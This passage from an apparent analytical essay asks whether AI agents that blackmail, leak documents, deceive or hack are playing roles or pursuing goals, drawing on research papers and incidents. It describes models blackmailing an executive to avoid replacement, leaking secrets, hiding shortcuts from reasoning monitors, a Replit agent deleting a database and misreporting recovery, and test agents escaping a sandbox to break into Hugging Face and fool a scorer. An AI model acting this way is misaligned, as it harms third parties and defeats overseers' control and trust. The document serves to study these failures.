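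One can check this by asking the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerating its reply. It may name a key the first time and a thimble the second. If it had chosen a key at the start, it should name the key every time. Similarly, a chatbot can be playing Sydney by the end of a conversation without having settled on that character at the beginning.

A chatbot can commit to an object in advance, though. Shanahan and colleagues note that one with a hidden internal monologue could write the object down there, and many current models do produce written reasoning before they answer. The rhyme experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed that a network can choose a word several tokens before writing it. Researchers therefore need to test in each case how firmly a model has committed to an object or a character. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters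 internally.

### Apparent deception and self-preservation

The framing lets Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of falsehood without crediting the network with beliefs. A chatbot may make something up, repeat an error contained in its weights, or play a character who deceives. An example of the second kind is a model whose training ended before December 2022 saying that France are the football world champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as playing an honest, well-informed person from 2018, the year France won.

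A chatbot's false answers follow different patterns depending on whether it made them up, learned them as errors, or was playing a deceptive character. If someone generates an answer many times, invented details tend to vary, whereas an error stored in the weights tends to stay the same. A deceptive character may also give a stable answer within one conversation, but its answers should change with what the listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a crooked dealer who is selling an overpriced car. One buyer knows the mileage but not the age, and the other knows the age but not the mileage. To play the dealer well, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so an investigator who plays both buyers can catch it.

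This is a good test of deceptive behavior, but it would work equally well on a human dealer. It identifies lies tailored to their audience without showing that such lies are less purposeful when a chatbot plays the dealer.

They treat self-preservation similarly. The chatbot told von Hagen that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Most characters who say "I" in the training data are humans, who have bodies to protect and fear death, so a model that continues humanlike dialogue may well reproduce their instinct for survival. It is less clear what the character would try to protect. Depending on the ideas about AI in the prompt and the training data, it might be a data center, the program running for all current users, or just the one conversation.

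In such cases, Shanahan and colleagues write, there is "no-one at home", only a chatbot playing someone who wants to survive. They also deny that the simulator uses its characters for its own ends, writing that "it is role-play all the way down". They do not conclude that such a character is harmless.

Their paper is mainly about base models, which have only been pretrained. They say it is "unclear" how further training affects the framing, and allow that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum may start to break down. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions for Sydney, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings. If he was right, Sydney fit the framing unusually well, and a modern assistant might fit it less well.

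### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue that a chatbot can still be described as playing a character after post-training. They propose that a network learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, someone who talks to Claude is mostly talking to this character.

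If the proposal is right, rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, so developers should ask what that character is like. This would explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. On this account, the training made a malicious Assistant more likely because people who secretly plant security holes are more likely than others to be malicious.

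The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The difference is hard to explain by looking only at the text the model learned to produce.

Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pattern of activity in GPT-4o controlled much of the emergent misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. It already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could push a model away from the assistant end of this direction,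 and it then behaved less like an assistant. This resembles what happened to Sydney, although nobody made such measurements on Sydney.

In a stranger case, Claude Opus 4 named a secret goal that training almost certainly did not produce. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a sentence in the model's private reasoning, about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories and essays about AI takeover. It needed a secret goal to complete the sentence, and it seems to have picked one that suited a fictional AI. The reasoning would have looked like a confession to a user who didn't know who wrote the opening.

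Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their model look better supported than it is. Patterns that a network keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns it acquires later. If so, researchers will mostly find the ones from pretraining.

### Is there anything behind the persona?

Marks and colleagues use "agent" to mean something that has preferences about the future, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and acts to bring about what it prefers. They think AI assistants sometimes do this. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues leave open whether all such behavior comes from the Assistant character, and describe a range of views.

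On one view, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, it is like a shoggoth, a tentacled alien from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a router, a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. If developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, for example, it might develop a router that switches personas whenever the user seems bored. The system would then tend to keep users engaged even if none of its characters cared about engagement.

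Marks and colleagues give an example of a system that misleads people without any character lying. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play someone who knows the results and lies. Or it might play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, for most questions and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when someone asks about the Olympics. In that second case, Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, and Alice never gets the question, so an investigator who examined only the characters would find nothing wrong.

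The limited evidence on this question is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. If the model were a shoggoth with firm goals of its own, there should be more sign of those goals outside its role as the Assistant.

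But in another experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If it landed heads, the user would set a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, it favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as a pure text predictor should. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside the Assistant's part. The network itself may have acquired these preferences, or the Assistant character may influence everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles which.

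More reinforcement learning during post-training could give language models goals that do not come from imitating a character. Networks with no pretraining on human text have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels through reinforcement learning alone, so their skill at pursuing a win cannot come from such imitation. Marks and colleagues did not find that their account of language models became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether that will last.

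### Whose goals, or no goals

Someone who says that Sydney was only playing a character may mean that the desire for Roose's love belonged to the character and not to the network. Or they may mean that there was no such desire and nothing was pursuing anything. The first statement locates a goal, and the second denies that there is one. Only the denial is deflationary, and people often reach it by the following argument:

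1. The system produced the words of a character who wanted something.
2. That goal belonged to the character and not to the network.
3. So nothing in the system was pursuing the goal.

The conclusion follows only if a character's goals never guide what the system does beyond making its text sound right. That condition holds for a murderer in a printed novel, whose plans can affect only later pages. It nearly held for Sydney, which, as Roose noted, could talk about hacking but not do it. It is much less plausible for an agent. If a model plays a determined engineer and a surrounding program runs every command the engineer types, the character's goal helps determine which files change. When a command fails, the model receives the error message and the engineer tries something else. By the definition used here, that system is goal-directed, whoever the goal belongs to. It may also have intent,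 if the network represents the engineer's reason and that representation guides the commands.

The comparison with human actors makes the denial sound more convincing than it is. An actor playing Macbeth does not kill the actor playing Duncan, because even in the role he keeps his own aims, such as finishing the performance and not hurting a colleague. But Shanahan and colleagues hold that a simulator has no goals of its own. If they are right, the simulator has no reason to stop the character from doing real harm, and any restraint has to come from the character or from the surrounding software.

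The main proponents of the framing do not rely on the deflationary argument. Both *Simulators* and Marks and colleagues use the framing to locate goals, and Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant's beliefs and intentions to predict what it will do. Shanahan and colleagues come closer to denying that a chatbot has goals. They write that it acts, but not for itself, and that it has no intentions in the literal sense. But they concede that once role-play affects the world through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot".

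A goal can be brief, so a deflationist cannot defend the missing premise just by pointing out that a few messages can bring on a role and a new conversation removes it. Sydney did break off its courtship to discuss rakes, but it resumed immediately afterward. It also told Roose that he did not love his wife, which was a different means to the same end than declaring its love. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than the single message from Gemini, but it is still weak, because a model that was repeating itself within a love story might have written much the same. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester has to change the story while keeping the goal available, or keep the story while making the goal unavailable, as later experiments have tried to do.

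### Moltbook

In early 2026, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook attracted attention because its agents seemed to be talking to each other about the people who ran them. An obvious reading is that the agents were role-playing, since their training data contain a lot of fiction about machines that discuss their makers in private, and a site only for agents is a natural setting for more of it.

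On Moltbook, the character may also have had a human author. In *The marionette theater of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood compares social-media agents in general to puppets on a patron's lap, since someone pays for the computer, sets the agent's policies and connects it to an account. He had not followed Moltbook closely, but he thought it "staged in a false way", because it was presented as a view of what bots say in private but depended on human attention. If an agent posts a complaint about its owner, the owner may have asked for the post or set up a persona that produced it, or the model may have continued the scene on its own. The post looks the same in each case, so a reader without the agent's instructions and logs cannot tell whose purpose it served, if any.

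If the owner dictated the post, it is evidence about the owner and reveals almost nothing about the model. If nobody asked for it, it shows which role the model tends to take in such a setting, which could matter once the agent has other tools. Underwood also points out that many social-media agents keep notes to remember people and plans later. Sydney's role ended with the conversation, but an agent that records its identity and plans can resume its role the next day.

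## Can playing a role be told apart from pursuing a goal?

The same threatening email can come from a model continuing a story about a cornered machine or from a model trying to keep itself running. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the setting and see whether the threats depend on the story or on what they would achieve.

Suppose an agent handles a company's email. It learns that an executive will switch it off at five o'clock and that he is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him. If the agent is playing a role, it should respond differently to a tester's changes to the scene than if it is pursuing a goal.

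| Change to the scene | If the agent is continuing a familiar story | If the agent is pursuing a result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove story cues, such as the countdown and the scandal, but keep the goal and a harmful way to reach it | Harmful acts become rare | Harmful acts continue |
| Keep the story but remove what the agent stands to gain | Threats continue | Threats stop |
| Tell the model that the situation is real | Little change, since characters in stories also take their world to be real | A change, if the model cares about real results or about passing tests |
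| Block the threat, for example by making the executive unreachable | The agent gives up, or threatens him anyway | The agent looks for another way to stay on |

These predictions distinguish a fixed pattern from goal-directed behavior. They are less useful for deciding whether a goal belongs to the network or to a character it is playing, because a model playing a resourceful character would also look for another route to the goal.

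### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was taking a more global direction, that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace Alex that day with a system that shared the new direction, and that Johnson was having an affair. The models were given no instruction to blackmail him.

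The researchers wrote the emails so that milder responses looked useless. Employees had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

Each model ran 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

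Anthropic then tested the possible motives separately. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, so being replaced was the only possible motive. In an espionage version, the emails guaranteed that the model would not be replaced, but its goal still conflicted with the company's new direction. A supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked it for confidential military blueprints.

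| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Espionage, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1 appears to follow the goal in its instructions. It stopped blackmailing when it had no such goal, and it leaked the blueprints in almost every run when it had the goal but faced no threat. Imitation of stories about machines fighting to survive cannot explain those leaks, though imitation of spy stories might. Claude Opus 4 fits the survival story better, since it kept blackmailing at nearly the same rate when its replacement was the only pressure left, but a goal of staying in operation would have the same effect. In their written reasoning, some models questioned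 the claim that the new system had the same priorities, some called self-preservation critical, and some made up rules that permitted it. Anthropic suspects a combination of causes.

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents in a single run. So knowing a secret was not enough to make a model use it. But this control removed the drama along with the motive, so both explanations predict that the blackmail would stop.

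Changing the goal is more informative. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight assigned goals, which formed four pairs of opposites. It did so 84% of the time when its goal was individual autonomy and 2% of the time when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Since the model leaked documents for opposite goals, it probably has no lasting attachment to either, but its behavior still depended on the goal it was assigned.

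Anthropic also reports that models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when the scene offered any, and turned to harmful ones when it did not. Even then they did not always choose blackmail. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed Johnson's wife instead, posing as an automated security alert, so that a crisis at home would distract him from the replacement. Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed the affair to the whole staff to damage his standing. These are single transcripts the researchers chose as examples, but they show models using different means toward the same result, which a single memorized scene would not produce.

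### Does the model think it is real?

In another version, Claude Opus 4 read a notice that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first work out which. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real 107 times, and it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of those runs. It wrote that it was in an evaluation 324 times and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. In the remaining runs, it did not commit to either.

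The model was far more restrained in its threats when it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it made threats because it knew nobody could get hurt, since it should then have threatened more freely in those cases. The model may behave well when it suspects that someone is checking. But the role-play reading can also explain the result, because a model that writes "this is an evaluation" has stepped outside the story and may continue as the cautious assistant instead of as Alex.

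The comparison is also flawed because it sorts runs by what the model wrote, and whatever led the model to write that the scene was real may also have led it to blackmail. A better test tells the model whether the scene is real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. They then ran the blackmail scene with a statement that the mailbox was a live corporate account. The model blackmailed in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the standing instructions and 20 with it in the user's message, compared with 13 when there was no such statement. These results show no clear effect in either direction. Without the statement, the model had rarely written that it suspected a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. Sutradhar and Roger also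 point out that behavior alone cannot show whether a model believes such a statement or just goes along with it.

Their experiment with goals is more revealing. An instruction to put results above ethics raised blackmail from 11 runs in 60 to 23. Instructions to serve the firm's clients without interruption, or to develop AI quickly or safely, did not raise it. If the model had been working out how to achieve its goal, the instruction about clients should also have raised blackmail, because the model could not serve them once it was switched off. The instruction about results may have worked less as a goal than as a description of the kind of agent to be.

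*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other researchers who altered a model's awareness of tests by changing its internal activity. Safety-related behavior shifted by different amounts and in different directions from model to model, so the pattern in Claude Opus 4 is not a general rule.

Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that turns a network's internal activity into sentences. When researchers applied it to runs in which Claude did not blackmail anyone and expressed no suspicion, the method still produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That makes good behavior in newer models harder to interpret. A replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) produced clear refusals in the espionage scene and some refusals in the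 blackmail scene that were cut off when the model ran out of space. But the scenes had been public for a year by then, and the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

### Lessons from apes

The best-known criticism of this research comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Observers thought she had invented a phrase for it. They recorded the most impressive feats and did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance.

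The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for the same success with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, with no grammar, so a simpler explanation was that he kept signing until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats these mistakes. They find too many anecdotes, unclear theories, language that assumes intent, and studies that often lack a control that could support a more mundane explanation. Researchers may give a model two conflicting instructions within a menacing story and count how often it follows the wrong one. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way after learning that another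 is better, and that would not be alarming.

They object to the blackmail scene in particular because its emails ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under pressure. In their view, the scene shows that models can produce such behavior but is little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

The objection about controls is only partly fair to Anthropic's experiment, which included versions without the threat or the conflict. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every study. But the experiment lacks a version like their dessert example, one that keeps the same conflict and options but removes the scandal, villain and countdown. That version would also test the first prediction in the table most directly.

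A second reply is that Anthropic was looking for failures of safety training, and a single reproducible failure is enough to refute the claim that the training always works. Engineers similarly load a beam until it cracks to learn where it is weak, even if nobody will ever put that much weight on it. On this view, the 96% measures how well the researchers designed a scenario to elicit blackmail. It should not be read as a forecast of behavior in real use, where Anthropic knew of no such blackmail.

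Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that misbehaves only because it follows instructions is less worrying, since people can tell it what to do. When Anthropic added direct orders not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37%, and espionage from 96% to 75%. The critics could answer that the model was again responding inconsistently to conflicting instructions. That may be right, but a company that had forbidden blackmail would still have a model that sometimes committed it.

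*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments are unrealistic and often lack hypotheses, and proposes tracking incidents in actual use. Those incidents have no contrived plot, but they usually lack a control condition.

### Where the blackmail came from

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for the origin of the behavior. They considered whether some part of Claude 4's training had accidentally rewarded it, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so it had not learned how to behave as an agent and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. On their account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would.

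They tested this by changing the AI's name. In a related scene about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the prompt was not called Claude. A goal built into the network should not depend on a name. Changing the name is close to removing a story cue while keeping the goal, so the result favors the role-play reading. The result also matters for the original experiment, where the AI was named Alex. However, the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

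Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on fiction about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail, but in one comparison the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to train the behavior away directly. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing a very similar temptation only cut misbehavior from 22% to 15%, averaged over three such scenes. When the examples also explained why the AI refused, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. If the model had only been matching each scene to its usual continuation, the examples of refusal in nearly identical scenes should have worked best. It seems to have learned something more general about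 how its character reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, although Kutasov and colleagues do not rule out harmful behavior in scenes they have not tried.

Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The Next Web (2026) took this explanation to mean that the model had learned a pattern and the test matched it, so the result was not mysterious in the way that genuine goals would be.

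The origin of a behavior does not establish how it works now. A teenager might learn from films that blackmail gets results, and then use it to get something they want. The deflationary reading also explains only some of the cases. It accounts for an AI that threatens someone about to switch it off, but not for models that leaked blueprints when nobody was threatening them, or for one that leaked them in support of opposite causes. A mixed explanation fits the evidence better, in which stories supplied much of the character and the prompt supplied the goal it served.

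### What a role changes inside the model

If playing a role only changes a model's words, its internal activity should still represent false statements as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 personas from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each persona, they collected false statements the persona would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and compared them with false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

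The researchers read the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its score so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If playing a role changed what the model represents as true, the scores for Darwin's errors should move from 0 toward 1. The researchers also challenged each false claim to see whether the model would stand by it, and asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

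A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it left the model's internal representation of what is true largely unchanged. Training could change that representation more. The last row of the table covers models with emergent misalignment.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
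| On the character's outlook and self-descriptions | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the shift for emergent misalignment comes from different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may track something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even so, "it was only playing a role" seems to cover quite different conditions. A model prompted to be Darwin still represents his errors as mostly false, whereas a model trained extensively in a character may partly adopt the character's view of the world. Alex existed only in a prompt, but developers train the default assistant at length.

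None of this measures goals. A spy using a false name keeps accurate beliefs and still pursues the mission, so a role that is shallow by this measure can still guide harmful actions.

### Whose objective is it?

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that showing that a model misleads someone because doing so serves an objective would not show that the objective is the model's own. Shkolnikov starts with a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals it, although nothing in the program aims to deceive anybody.

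Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to see how far they differ from the coins. The models played Alpha, a trading system that had used an illegal tip and then had to answer a question about it from a manager called Amy. Shkolnikov measured the probability of each answer before the software picked one, so that a chance pick would not be mistaken for a preference. The preference for hiding the tip was higher when Amy did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, so it mattered whether the answer could mislead her. But the effect was much larger when the question was phrased positively (59 and 25 points) than when it was phrased negatively (8 points and 1 point).

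A further comparison, which Shkolnikov treats as exploratory, gave Alpha the objective of maximizing returns. In Gemma, this raised concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip protected the profits and by 3 points when hiding it would forfeit them. A system pursuing profit should have become more honest in the second case. The model seems to have been acting partly as a greedy trader would be expected to act, whether or not doing so protected the profits.

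The last experiment tested where the strategy came from. Giving the models an objective and a reason to hide the tip had much less effect than telling them to hide it, which raised concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

A model's output depends on its training, its input and the random choice of tokens. If the prompt contains an objective, the prompt can explain the behavior. If researchers remove the objective from the prompt, the model may have learned it from training data. If an agent keeps going for hours, the surrounding program may be restarting it after each failure. In every design that Shkolnikov considers, a source outside the model is enough to explain the behavior, so the behavior cannot establish that there is also a source inside it.

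This is a strong argument against inferring from the blackmail results that Claude had developed ambitions of its own, but a weaker one against the claim that a model pursues goals. A network can get a lasting goal only from its training, so if goals from training never count as its own, no experiment of this kind could find one. Shkolnikov also requires that an objective organize the system's behavior, and researchers can test that without settling where the objective came from.

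Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a practical version of the same problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a detector of deceptive AI requires correctly labeled examples. But to label a message as strategic deception, researchers must know what the model believed and was trying to achieve, which is roughly what the detector is supposed to detect.

They illustrate the problem with a dog that whines at the door as though it needed to relieve itself, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doubts it, a learned habit is more likely. Shkolnikov's experiment with Amy is the same kind of test, and its result suggests more than a fixed habit, although the large effect of wording makes that conclusion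 less certain.

In a case closer to real use, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think this would need investigation. They are also unsure whether a model that plays a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone. They recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behavior changes to match.

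### A system's own words

What a system writes about its own reasoning is the most tempting evidence that it is pursuing a goal, but it may be unreliable. In the blackmail scene, GPT-4.5 reasoned that the "best strategic move" was to use Johnson's personal situation, and Anthropic concluded that models had arrived at harmful actions through calculation. Summerfield and colleagues call such passages suggestive but warn against reading them literally. In experiments they describe, researchers gave models a hint to the right answer. The models often switched to that answer, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time.

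A model's written reasoning can still influence what the model does, even when it leaves out other influences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites work in which researchers changed how often a model acted covertly by adding remarks about being in a test to its reasoning or removing them.

A system's later explanation of its behavior is even weaker evidence. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. When he asked about the deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also told him he could not restore the data, but he then did.

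One of Shkolnikov's experiments suggests how such an explanation can arise. The models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When they were asked later which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten because they had not settled on one, as in the game of twenty questions. When the text contained a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. Once an answer had appeared, their explanations fitted it, whichever option it was.

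In the same way, the Replit agent's account of panicking could have originated when Lemkin asked. People who destroy something by mistake often write that they panicked, so the message is weak evidence of a feeling or a motive. A reply that it only predicts text would also have been weak evidence for the deflationary reading, because that sentence is in the training data. The commands the agent ran, and anything it wrote before running them, are better evidence.

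Even reasoning from before the act can lose its value if training interferes with it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

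The model need not have meant to hide anything. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that avoids a penalty more common, and a silent shortcut avoids this penalty as well as honest work does. Sutradhar and Roger similarly warn that their own method, which rewarded a model for not mentioning where its false facts came from, may have taught it to stop mentioning the source without making it believe the facts more firmly.

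Smith and colleagues (2025) thought that the written reasoning of models at the time was a sound basis for labeling deception, but they doubted that it would always be enough. Anyone who relies on an agent's reasoning, including that of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, therefore needs to know what the agent's training rewarded and penalized.

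## Were the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face only extending text?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Although this happened during a test, the servers and private data were real. The case is harder to explain with the deflationary readings than the blackmail scene is, because the agents worked for days, ran into obstacles that nobody had written for them, and wrote out reasoning before they acted.

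The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They mention that OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning, so it is probably less distorted than that of the model in Google's faulty training run. OpenAI published its own account on the same day in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

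### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Agents were told they would fail if they got the flag any other way. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to prevent internet access and contact with other agents. But the agents could install software through a shared service that had internet access.

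About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

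On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and used the shared service to leave a note asking for ideas. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. Within a few hours, more than 50 were exchanging messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, took assignments from coordinators and passed on their notes when their time was running out.

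They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program. An agent that submitted this flag would have received full marks. But agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. An AI model used transcripts to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.

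About 700 agents took part in the attack, using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. The agents' scores did not improve. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests on July 20.

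METR writes that the agents "believed" and "hoped" various things. This is the language of Dennett's intentional stance, and using it does not show whether the agents had beliefs or hopes.

### Doing what OpenAI asked

Two weeks after the first note, and one day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the system had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had found its way out by cheating. But an agent that cheats has not done what it was asked, any more than a student who steals the answers to an exam. METR's findings, published five weeks later, show that the instructions ruled out every route except the intended flaw. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server,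 not HF infra."

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was definitely not an acceptable way to complete the task. He was willing to call the behavior "rogue" because it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The transcripts are evidence against this too. METR used an AI model to check a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. The check found that the agents often wrote that they knew, and METR saw no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then gave its reasons for continuing: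 "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the evidence better. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risks, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

Woodward's remark is partly true, because the agents did not take up an aim unrelated to their work. OpenAI had set them a test, and most of what they did was an attempt to pass it or to help other agents pass. This explains where their goal came from, but it doesn't show that they had no goal.

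### One model, run many times

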